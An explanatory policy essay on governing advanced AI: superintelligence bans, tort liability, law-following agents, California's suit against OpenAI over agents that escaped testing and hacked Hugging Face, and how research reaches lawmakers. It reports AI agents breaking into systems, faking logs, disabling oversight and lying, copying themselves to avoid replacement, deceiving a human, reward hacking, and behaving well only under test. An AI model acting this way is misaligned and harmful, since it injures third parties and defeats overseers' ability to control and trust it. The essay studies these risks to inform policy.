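Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that states could agree because a system nobody can control would take power from all of them. Browne (2026) calls this shared interest perhaps "the surest foundation for cooperation we have". But a government that expects to control the system, or suspects that a rival will cheat, still has a reason to continue developing it. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a peer cited weapons agreements that more than 98% of the world's nations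 have ratified. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can look for particular substances, but a data centre training a forbidden model may look the same as one training a permitted model.

### Is the evidence strong enough?

In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the British government said that superintelligence is uncertain but that its possibility "must be taken seriously", and that the AI Security Institute was gathering evidence on the risks. Cohen responds to this kind of caution by arguing that governments cannot wait until someone finds a safe method, because someone might build the dangerous agent first. He also complains that many academics dismiss the argument as speculation, or say they are more worried about something else, without finding a flaw in either of its steps.

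His explanation of industry opposition is less convincing. He said the resistance of the investors who fought SB 1047 made sense only if they thought the risks were possible. But companies also oppose rules that are expensive to follow, even when they expect never to cause a disaster.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", reject the case for a ban more completely. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, which would leave time to correct mistakes. They prefer to make society more resilient, and warn that restricting who may build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few hands. The Hugging Face attack counts against their argument from slow adoption, because it did not depend on any customer adopting the agents, but the company contained it quickly, which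 fits their case for resilience.

The economic case for a pause depends on how much it would reduce the chance of losing control of AI. By a rough calculation using Apollo Research's figure of $550 trillion for the worst loss of control, a one-year pause that cost $500 billion in delayed benefits would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that outcome by about 0.09 percentage points, or 1 in 1,100. Supporters of a ban think the true reduction is far larger. Sceptics can answer that nobody has measured it, and that a pause in one country might increase the danger if a less careful developer elsewhere took the lead.

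Lawmakers have sometimes set limits before the science made them necessary. The same peer recalled that Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment proposed stopping experiments on human embryos at 14 days, well before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. The rule was easy to enforce because a laboratory only had to count the days. Researchers have not yet found anything as simple to count for superintelligence.

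## Liability and AI agents that must obey the law

Unlike a ban, liability law doesn't require lawmakers to define in advance what developers must not build. Companies may build what they like but have to pay for the damage it causes, which gives them a reason to be careful. American courts can also apply their existing liability rules to AI agents without waiting for a new statute. Legal scholars disagree about whether those rules are strong enough, and some also propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal acts.

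### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to process claims. The agent needs a medical record that a hospital has been slow to send. It finds a flaw in the hospital's network, breaks in and copies the record, and in the process crashes the system that tracks medication. A patient receives a double dose and is injured, and the hospital spends $400,000 on repairs.

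Nobody told the agent to break in, and neither the patient nor the hospital has a contract with the agent's developer. If they sue the developer for negligence, they have to prove that it owed them a duty of care, that its carelessness breached this duty and caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The hospital may fail on the last point, because negligence law usually doesn't cover purely financial losses.

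Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with explosives. A contractor who takes every precaution still has to pay if a blast cracks a neighbour's wall.

Negligence and strict liability give a developer different incentives. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $10 million in harm, and better isolation would cut the chance to 1% at a cost of $300,000 a year. Isolation would prevent $400,000 of expected harm a year (0.04 × $10 million), so a careful developer would pay for it. The remaining 1% chance amounts to $100,000 a year. Under negligence, the victims bear that cost because the developer was careful. Under strict liability, the developer bears it, and a developer whose agent earns less than that has a reason to withdraw it.

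Under strict liability, a court also does not have to decide what a careful AI developer would have done, which is difficult while the industry has few agreed standards. But developers pay even for accidents they could not have prevented at a reasonable cost, so some useful products may never be released.

### Punishing near-catastrophes

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability. In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. With advanced AI there may be no such precaution, because nobody knows how to make the system reliably safe. The mistake may be releasing it at all, and courts seldom examine that choice. Weil would therefore treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities.

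Strict liability still does little about the worst outcomes, because a developer that causes a catastrophe can't pay for it. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Punitive damages go beyond compensation, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either.

Some invented figures show how this would work. Suppose that a fault in an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can ignore most of it because it could never pay $1 trillion. Suppose that the same fault has a 5% chance each year of causing a small accident like the one at the hospital. To make the developer take the catastrophe into account, a court would have to set punitive damages for each small accident at:

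$100 million / 0.05 = $2 billion

The developer would then expect to pay $100 million a year on average, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

A jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and many AI evaluators distrust that kind of estimate. American constitutional law also limits punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be lawful. If the patient and the hospital lost $2 million between them, Weil's award would be 1,000 times that amount. The Court lets juries consider harm that nearly happened, but mainly harm to the person who is suing. The method also works only if a smaller accident comes before the catastrophe, because otherwise a court would have nothing to punish in time.

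### Who intended the break-in?

Many laws depend on a person's state of mind. The main federal hacking statute, for example, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. In the hospital case neither the insurer nor the developer intended the break-in, and it is doubtful whether an AI agent can intend anything.

The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts apply objective standards to the people and companies behind an AI agent instead of looking for a state of mind in the machine. A court could ask whether the agent behaved as carefully as a reasonable person would have, or presume that it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. In their view, a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with software. If a human claims handler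 had hacked the hospital to do the job faster, the insurer might well have had to pay, so it should not escape liability because it used an AI agent.

This approach avoids the problem that Arnold and Llerena found in SB 53, where a company's duty to report an incident can depend on whether its agents deceived it. But it works better for compensation than for criminal liability. Kolt and colleagues note that many areas of law rely on intent and *mens rea* (a guilty mind), which courts cannot straightforwardly apply to AI systems.

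### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, much depends on what the people behind an agent could foresee. In a negligence case, courts may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the developer owed the injured person a duty, whether it took enough care, and whether its carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury (proximate cause). The hospital agent's developer could argue on each question that nobody could have predicted a software agent would injure a patient by looking for a missing record.

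*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), an Institute for Law & AI paper on personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, responds to this defence. It argues that AI systems are opaque and unpredictable because developers choose accuracy and efficiency over interpretability, rather than by nature, and that developers should not benefit in court from that choice.

The paper proposes keeping existing rules where they already favour injured people. Elsewhere, its largest change would be to the first stage, the question of duty. A judge would apply a general rule about who owes a duty to whom, such as that developers of autonomous agents owe a duty to people whom the agents could physically injure, instead of asking whether this particular patient's injury was foreseeable. The detailed facts would matter only at the later stages, where the patient would still have to prove that the developer was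 careless and that the injury was not too remote. Under either approach, a patient who loses on duty loses the whole case, often before a jury hears any evidence.

A computer scientist might object to the paper's premise because, although developers choose to build systems they cannot fully explain, no known method would let them build equally capable ones that they can. The paper's conclusion still holds if the relevant choice is instead the decision to release a system without fully understanding it. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the hospital recover its $400,000.

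### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to the suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and later incidents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also cites OpenAI's own warnings about the danger of AI-powered cyberattacks, which the company had been making for nearly a decade.

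Whether the hack was foreseeable depends on how a court describes it. OpenAI's agents got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI may not have been able to foresee that route, but it could much more easily have foreseen that agents trained to hack might escape from a weak test environment. California relies on this more general description, which is similar to the approach the institute's paper recommends for courts deciding whether a duty exists.

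California sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, rather than for negligence. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other people's systems without authorisation. Public nuisance is a very old legal theory for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing puts so many companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users at risk that the testing's benefits to society cannot justify it.

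Both claims suit a government that wants to stop a dangerous practice before anyone is badly hurt, because the state does not need an injured patient to make its case. If the state wins, a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which a negligence suit for compensation would not normally achieve.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the other remedies the state wants. OpenAI would have to return money or property acquired through unfair competition, give up any profits from the misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. The penalty would apply separately to the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

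The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted only the 80 or so times OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents, the maximum would be about 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a trivial sum for such a company. If it counted a misleading safety statement once for each of 1 million users, the maximum would be $5 billion.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot". Weil wants punitive damages for accidents like this, but California has not asked for them.

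OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out has some basis. According to NPR, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. That might persuade a judge that the risk is hard to control, but it is not a complete defence, because American courts have long accepted in negligence cases that a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI also told the Associated Press that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

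The suit supports Kaminski's point that litigation reveals hidden information. The public learned of the 80 losses of control because OpenAI had disclosed the number to the attorney general's office. But the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case continues, a court can order the company to hand over more.

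Bonta also cites OpenAI's safety research, including a report published in the autumn that found AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The report cannot show what OpenAI knew in July, but it supports the claim that the danger continues. But a company that expects its research to be quoted in a complaint has a reason to publish less of it.

Other states have also turned to general laws. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the suits that eight state attorneys general each filed against OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk. The California case is still at the stage of allegations, and no court has ruled on either claim.

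### What lawsuits cannot reach

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues support stronger liability rules but give several reasons not to rely on lawsuits alone. They doubt that stronger rules would be enough where an illegal act could do great harm.

Insolvency is one reason liability can fail to make companies careful enough. A company worth $5 billion can pay at most $5 billion, even if it causes $100 billion of damage, so it has a financial reason to spend on safety as if the accident would do only $5 billion of damage. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to inspect them and charge careless ones more. But an insurer can become insolvent too, and none could cover the largest catastrophes.

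Causation is also hard to prove. Suppose criminals normally break into 100 hospitals a year, and the number rises to 130 after a new AI model is released. The model probably caused 30 of the break-ins, but nobody can tell which. For any one hospital, the chance that the model was responsible is 30/130, or about 23%. American civil courts usually require more than 50%, so all 130 hospitals could lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 30 break-ins its model caused. An agent that deletes or fakes its logs, as some of OpenAI's did, further weakens the evidence.

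Some harms are also too large or too final for compensation. A court can order a developer to pay a dead patient's family, but it cannot bring the patient back. If an AI system killed millions of people or overthrew a government, there might be no working court to hear the case.

O'Keefe and colleagues give most weight to AI agents used by government. American law protects officials and the state from many lawsuits, so the threat of damages is weak where AI agents might hold the most power. They illustrate this with a fictional president who, in 2032, secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. A human officer could refuse the order, and might fear prosecution for obeying it. An AI agent built only to obey would carry it out, and the president might be immune from prosecution.

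### Agents that refuse illegal orders

They propose building agents that refuse to break the law. O'Keefe introduced the idea in 2022 in posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, and developed it into a law review article with Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. A law-following agent serves its user loyally, but only within the law. The article contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its user more harm than good.

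In the hospital example, suppose the break-in would save the insurer $50,000 and had a 2% chance of leading to a $1 million court judgment. The expected cost is $20,000, so a henchman would break in. The threat of liability would stop it only if the chance of a judgment rose above 5% or the judgment exceeded $2.5 million. A law-following agent would not make this calculation, but would tell the insurer that it had no lawful way to get the record and wait.

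O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to prefer AI agents that will break the law for them, because every legal limit makes it harder for an agent to do what its user wants. Developers therefore have less reason to build law-following agents unless the law requires them to.

Older proposals for law-abiding machines involved translating legal rules into computer code. That can work for a speed limit, but not for a rule such as "take reasonable care". O'Keefe and colleagues instead rely on language models' ability to read statutes and court decisions as ordinary text. An agent could look up the current law, reason about it and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. They also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. They compare this to the invention of corporate personhood, though they do not propose to make agents legal persons.

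They prefer law to ethics as the standard partly because a few companies would otherwise choose the values. In a democracy, people can vote for the legislators who write the laws. Lawyers also mostly agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning, but no court settles disputes about ethics.

#### Who would check

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in sensitive government roles to be tested before deployment and used only if they reach a minimum score. They do not settle who would run the test. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter version for the general public, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that officials should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it government power.

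The article's position on private companies is more tentative. Compulsory approval would protect the public's interest in having its basic laws obeyed, but it could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. A lighter rule would require developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how well the agents follow them in tests. Lawmakers could combine this with liability after the fact, for example by holding anyone who deploys a henchman strictly liable.

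They also suggest ways to make henchmen less useful. Anyone whom a henchman tricked into a bad contract could cancel it. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a digital ID certifying that it had passed a law-following test. Chip makers could design chips that run only certified agents, although that would give whoever issued the certificates a great deal of power.

### Can a machine know what the law requires?

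The simplest objection to law-following AI is that it may be unnecessary. A sceptic commenting on *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, one of the original posts, argued that an AI system that follows human preferences will obey obviously good laws anyway. But that depends on whose preferences it follows, since a criminal's agent could break the law by doing exactly what its user wants. O'Keefe had also never proposed that AI systems obey every law, only a defined set. The 2025 article gives priority to the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law.

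Knowing what those laws mean is harder. An agent relying on its own reading of a statute might reach a conclusion that no judge would accept, and thousands of copies could act on it at once. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict how a court would rule instead. But many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, and an agent might treat bribing the judge or hiding evidence as a way to make its prediction come true. O'Keefe and colleagues draw their answer from how federal judges handle unclear state law. A federal judge sometimes has to predict how the state's highest court would decide, and that prediction isn't supposed to depend on whether a judge there takes bribes.

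Laws can also conflict. An American court might order a company to hand over emails that European data protection law forbids it to send abroad. Limiting the agent's duties to a core of serious laws removes many conflicts, since most countries prohibit murder and theft, but it doesn't remove this one. An agent facing it should probably stop and ask a lawyer. Conflict can arise within one government too. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require federal AI agents to reject a president's interpretation of the law, since the president has authority to interpret it for the executive branch.

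An agent could also do harm without breaking any law. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, one of the idea's supporters concedes that the law will always have gaps, that clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and that exploiting a loophole is legal by definition. The essay therefore proposes that Congress vote on each high-risk government use of AI, somewhat as the Senate confirms senior officials. Kolt and colleagues point to actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. Legislators wrote existing laws with people in mind, so preventing such harm would require changing the law, even if AI systems obeyed it perfectly.

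#### Can anyone test obedience?

A regulator that wants to be 95% confident that an agent breaks the law in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks would need about 30,000 realistic tests in a row without a violation. An agent that met this standard could still break the law almost 100 times a day if its copies together carried out 1 million tasks a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on which laws it breaks.

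The bigger problem is that an agent may recognise the test. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, finds the legal side workable but the engineering much less certain. The law already recognises some actors that are not full legal persons, but if an agent obeyed the law only during the test, its developer could gain legal protection from the appearance of obedience. A law-following test is therefore better at catching agents that are careless about the law than agents that conceal their behaviour.

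Perfect obedience may not be desirable. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent should sometimes be able to take an action that may be illegal, because people do not expect perfect compliance with every law and some disobedience helps legal systems evolve. They also worry that if every agent followed the same court rulings, one trial judge could change the behaviour of all of them overnight.

In August 2025, a workshop in Cambridge supported by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency brought together more than 40 scholars, including lawyers and computer scientists, to discuss these questions. The resulting report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) covers the limits of liability, the testing of legal reasoning and the dangers of enforcing every law perfectly, without claiming a consensus.

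### Pay afterwards or prove beforehand

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many legal scholars prefer rules that apply after harm occurs. Companies know more about their own systems than regulators do, so it makes sense to give them an incentive to take precautions and let them choose which ones. Many computer scientists want technical duties to apply before deployment, because they have seen how hard it is to predict or correct a capable agent once it is running. Cohen and colleagues' proposed ban on long-term planning agents is the strictest version of that view.

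The division does not follow the two professions exactly. The law-following article has four authors who work in law, yet they want compulsory tests for government agents. Noam Kolt, a Hebrew University law professor who co-wrote the *Science* paper proposing the ban, was arguing for early action before agents were common. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Kolt observed that companies do not bear the cost of harm spread across a whole society, so the market gives them little reason to prevent it. Most proposed AI rules at the time dealt with immediate harms such as bias. Kolt proposed five principles for "algorithmic preparedness", drawing on how public health and climate policy prepare for rare disasters.

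A later article by Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, explains why ordinary legal incentives may work poorly on the agents themselves. Employers control employees through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit, but an AI agent has no salary to lose, and it may act too quickly for anyone to supervise and reach decisions that nobody can interpret. Kolt still includes liability among three principles for governing agents. The other two are visibility, so that people can see what agents are doing, and inclusivity, so that agents benefit people besides their users.

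*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that people adopted autonomous agents before anyone could make them safe, contrary to what two computer scientists had assumed. It also rejects the assumption that the legal system will adapt to superintelligence without special effort.

How much lawmakers should rely on liability or on testing before deployment depends largely on the harm. The patient in the hospital example is alive, can identify the agent and can sue a company with money, so liability works fairly well there. It works badly against an agent that has escaped to an unknown server, or one that acts for an official whom nobody can sue. In those cases, a test before deployment may be the only safeguard. Lawmakers can use both, as they do for drivers, who need a licence and still have to pay for accidents. They would then have to decide how much a passed test should count in court. If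 they followed California's rule for AI audits, which treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive, the injured patient could still argue a case.

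## How much research reaches lawmakers, and whose

Whether lawmakers favor lawsuits after harm occurs or tests beforehand depends partly on how dangerous they think AI agents are. Few legislators read technical papers, so most learn about the danger from summaries. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, provide its staff.

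### A report without recommendations

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. A writing team of over 30 people drafts the text and sends it to specialists in each subject. A full draft then goes to advisers nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from about 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decide which comments to act on. China nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, but the United States, where most leading models come from, is not listed as having nominated one.

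The writers may cite work that no journal has reviewed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) points out that they choose sources on their own judgement of originality, impact and openness about methods. Public health has a formal scoring system, GRADE, for deciding which studies are good enough to guide policy. AI research moves too fast for the writers to wait for journals, but a legislator has to trust their choice of sources.

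The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies. Its section on loss of control, for example, notes that keeping AI systems out of critical infrastructure would give up some benefits, and that letting them in would increase the risk if safeguards failed, but it leaves the choice to governments. This restraint probably helps countries with very different AI laws support the same document, although it also lets each government read the evidence as support for what it already wanted to do.

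Where experts disagree, the AI report describes both views. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report cites six works for the worried view and four for the sceptical one but does not estimate how many experts hold each, so a legislator cannot tell from it whether the field is evenly divided. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ties its wording to probabilities, so that "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. The AI report gives no such figure for loss of control and calls the likelihood uncertain.

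### What has overtaken the February assessment

According to the writers, a severe loss of control would need AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity. In February they judged that AI systems did not yet have these abilities. Agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but they lost track of longer ones. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But they could not complete important steps in copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

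The paper uses evidence published before December 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had kept up an attack on Hugging Face for several days, which took abilities far beyond those the paper describes. The attack still falls outside the paper's definition of loss of control because people regained control.

Bengio's team published two short "Key Updates" between editions in autumn 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for an annual report. A press release, International AI Safety Report (2025), announced the second. These updates shorten the delay, but the writers still have to wait for someone to publish the evidence. Some of it had arrived by February, and at the launch Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

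### The UN panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members from all regions, and Bengio is a co-chair. The panel warned in its Preliminary Report (UN, 2026) that safeguards could not keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The UN released the report on 1 July 2026, eight days before the first recorded action in the attack on Hugging Face.

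On 21 September the UN panel published a brief on the attack itself, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which summarises two lessons. The more obvious is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Bengio said that the three conditions for loss of control had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

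Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel on why the cause of an AI system's failure matters. If a system makes a mistake because it lacks knowledge, developers can often fix the problem by making it more capable. If it is pursuing the wrong goal, more capability can make things worse, because the system pursues that goal more effectively. A law that only required stronger barriers around test environments would address OpenAI's cybersecurity failure, but it would do less about an agent that understands the barriers and plans around them.

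The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July attack meets this definition, which is close to the wording in the EU Code of Practice. Bengio therefore helps lead two bodies whose definitions classify the attack in opposite ways. An official who quotes either body needs to say which definition applies.

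Other researchers are less worried. In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak. It also advised policymakers to treat this rating as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling", since nobody knows whether safety research will keep up with AI's abilities. The sceptics and the UN panel disagree on how alarmed to be, but both want governments to keep watching.

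The panel has written mainly for diplomats. It prepared the Preliminary Report for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July. According to Mila, the panel's next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

### From the report to a hearing in Sacramento

The International AI Safety Report's influence on legislation is easier to trace. On 27 May 2025, while SB 53 was before the California Legislature, an Assembly committee held a hearing on the risks of AI. Ten of the 113 footnotes in its staff's background paper, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), refer to the first edition of the international report. Staff used the report to define AI agents and sort the risks of frontier models, and they quoted its passage on the evidence dilemma. The report also reached SB 53 indirectly,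 because the first California panel quoted the same passage and lawmakers named that panel in the bill's findings.

The staff also described several safety findings:

- An AI system learned to win points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and catching fire instead of finishing the race.
- During testing, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and claimed to have impaired vision.
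- A model that was due for replacement put its own code on the computer intended for its successor.
- Models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack their opponent.

The staff left out some details of the research. They wrote that the copying model's behaviour suggested "a goal of self-preservation". Bengio's team describes such an experiment more cautiously in the 2026 report, noting that the researchers had only presented the files to the model as its own code and weights. In related tests, researchers had told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". For the chess study, the staff cited an article in *Time* instead of the research itself. They did warn legislators that all of this happened in research settings, and that experts disagreed considerably about the risk because the evidence was still limited.

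Legislators also heard from sceptics. The half of the paper on automated decisions relies repeatedly on a book by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AI will transform society quickly. The staff called the risks of frontier models possibly catastrophic but "for the moment, speculative and remote"; little more than a year later, AI agents had attacked a real company.

In the hearing paper, the staff argued for outside auditors so that developers would not "grade their own homework". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, used almost the same words in September 2026 when her auditing bill became law. The phrase is common, so the similarity alone is weak evidence of influence. The evidence is stronger because the bill came from the committee's chair and dealt with a problem the paper had discussed at length.

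### How much evidence to ask for

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, and researchers disagree about how much evidence a government should require before acting. In *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, several of whom had worked on the first California panel, argued that AI policy should both use scientific evidence and help generate it. Earlier that year, the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned that demanding evidence before acting can become an excuse for delay. They cited the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as examples, as the California panel also did.

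Both groups value evidence, and both want governments to make companies produce more of it. This matters because companies hold most of the relevant facts. Bengio's team notes that developers know which safety problems arose during training and how their models performed in internal tests, but keep much of this private. Legislators who wait for proof before requiring disclosure may wait indefinitely, because they would get that proof through disclosure.

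The harder cases are rules that cost companies a lot. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a new kind of agent will cause $10 billion of damage within a year. A compulsory test would halve the damage and cost developers $100 million. The expected saving is:

0.05 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $250 million

The test is worth requiring, even though there is a 95% chance that nothing would have gone wrong. A government that required proof that harm was more likely than not would leave the agents untested. But if the true chance of harm is 1%, the saving falls to $50 million, less than the test costs. The rule pays for itself only if the chance is above 2%, and nobody can yet measure it that precisely. A cheap reporting rule that helped to distinguish 1% from 5% would be a sensible first step on either view. Early rules should also be easy to revise, since the measure they rely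 on may go out of date, as with compute thresholds.

Bommasani accepts that evidence and agreement often come slowly and that governments sometimes make important policy without consulting scientists. He wants to pursue both evidence and agreement aggressively so that lawmakers do not have to act without them. This works for harms that build up gradually, but less well for the danger that Michael Cohen and his co-authors described in *Science* in 2024, because the decisive evidence that an agent can escape control might come only when it escapes.

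### What state committees take from research

A hearing paper shows that staff used particular studies, but not how much of the research legislators hear about. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for American states. They found that legislatures or governors in 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and that 18 of these committees had published reports.

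The team compared the risks in those reports with the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents. The repository covers human–computer interaction and related fields, including AI ethics and governance. The team counted a risk if a report mentioned it, however briefly.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
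| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

The committees and researchers largely agreed about discrimination and misinformation, but no state report mentioned AI systems pursuing their own goals. The overall difference between the risks each group identified was statistically significant (p = 0.015). The paper's text gives the share of reports on cyberattacks and weapons as 13%, which is impossible with 18 reports. Its table gives 16%, which corresponds to three reports.

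The reports behind the zero include California's 2023 report on generative AI but not the 2025 panel's report, which does discuss loss of control. Nearly all of them date from before the Hugging Face attack. The team acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the database contains documents chosen for listing AI risks, while the committees also had to write about jobs, schools and public services. The figures show that ordinary state committees were not discussing loss of control. California learned about it from a panel that the governor had chosen for the purpose.

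The committees gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks. The team scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits and risks in each of nine areas, such as health and education. The 18 reports together scored 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits in government services and 21 for risks. The reports mentioned no risks in farming.

The reports matter because they can lead to laws. Migineishvili and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Parinandi and others that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. That may be partly because states that already want to regulate AI set up committees.

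#### Scoring the laws themselves

Another approach is to examine policy texts directly. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores how strongly a proposal emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. They developed the scoring criteria with expert advice and tested them on 10 to 28 documents for each goal.

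Part of the method compares the words in a policy with the words in the criteria. In a much simplified version, suppose that a bill uses "incident" four times and "export" three times, and that the first word belongs to safety and the second to national security. The similarity between the bill and each goal is the count for that goal's word divided by the length of the bill's list of counts:

- safety: 4 / √(4² + 3²) = 0.8
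- national security: 3 / √(4² + 3²) = 0.6

The bill emphasises safety somewhat more. But a bill that abolished incident reporting could get the same score as one that required it. Carvão and colleagues add detailed criteria and a trained model to such comparisons, and they say their scores measure emphasis, not whether a policy is good or would work.

They developed the tool partly because some policymakers already ask commercial chatbots to interpret and score AI bills. The chatbots' answers vary with the model and the wording of the question, and the value judgements behind them are hard to see. A legislator who relies on a chatbot may also get a summary of research on AI risk from a product made by a company the bill would regulate.

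Neither study counts how often laws cite research. Such a count would miss much of the influence of research, because bills normally have no footnotes. SB 53 is unusual in naming a panel of experts. Lawmakers more often learn about research from staff papers, where a reader can check the sources, or from conversations that leave no record.

### Who gets to advise

The same researchers recur in this advice. Bengio chairs the international report, co-chairs the UN panel, led one of the groups that wrote the EU's Code of Practice and co-wrote the proposal to ban some long-term planning agents. Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers of California's 2025 report, helped write the 2026 international report, as did Casper. Narayanan and Kapoor, both sceptics, also took part.

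#### Money and advocacy

Bengio has a stake in one proposed solution. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build a new kind of AI that people can trust. Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million on 16 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. Five days later, the UN panel he co-chairs published its criticism of how companies train AI agents. The 2026 international report lists non-agentic systems that are "trustworthy by design" as a possible research direction, which is close to LawZero's aim.

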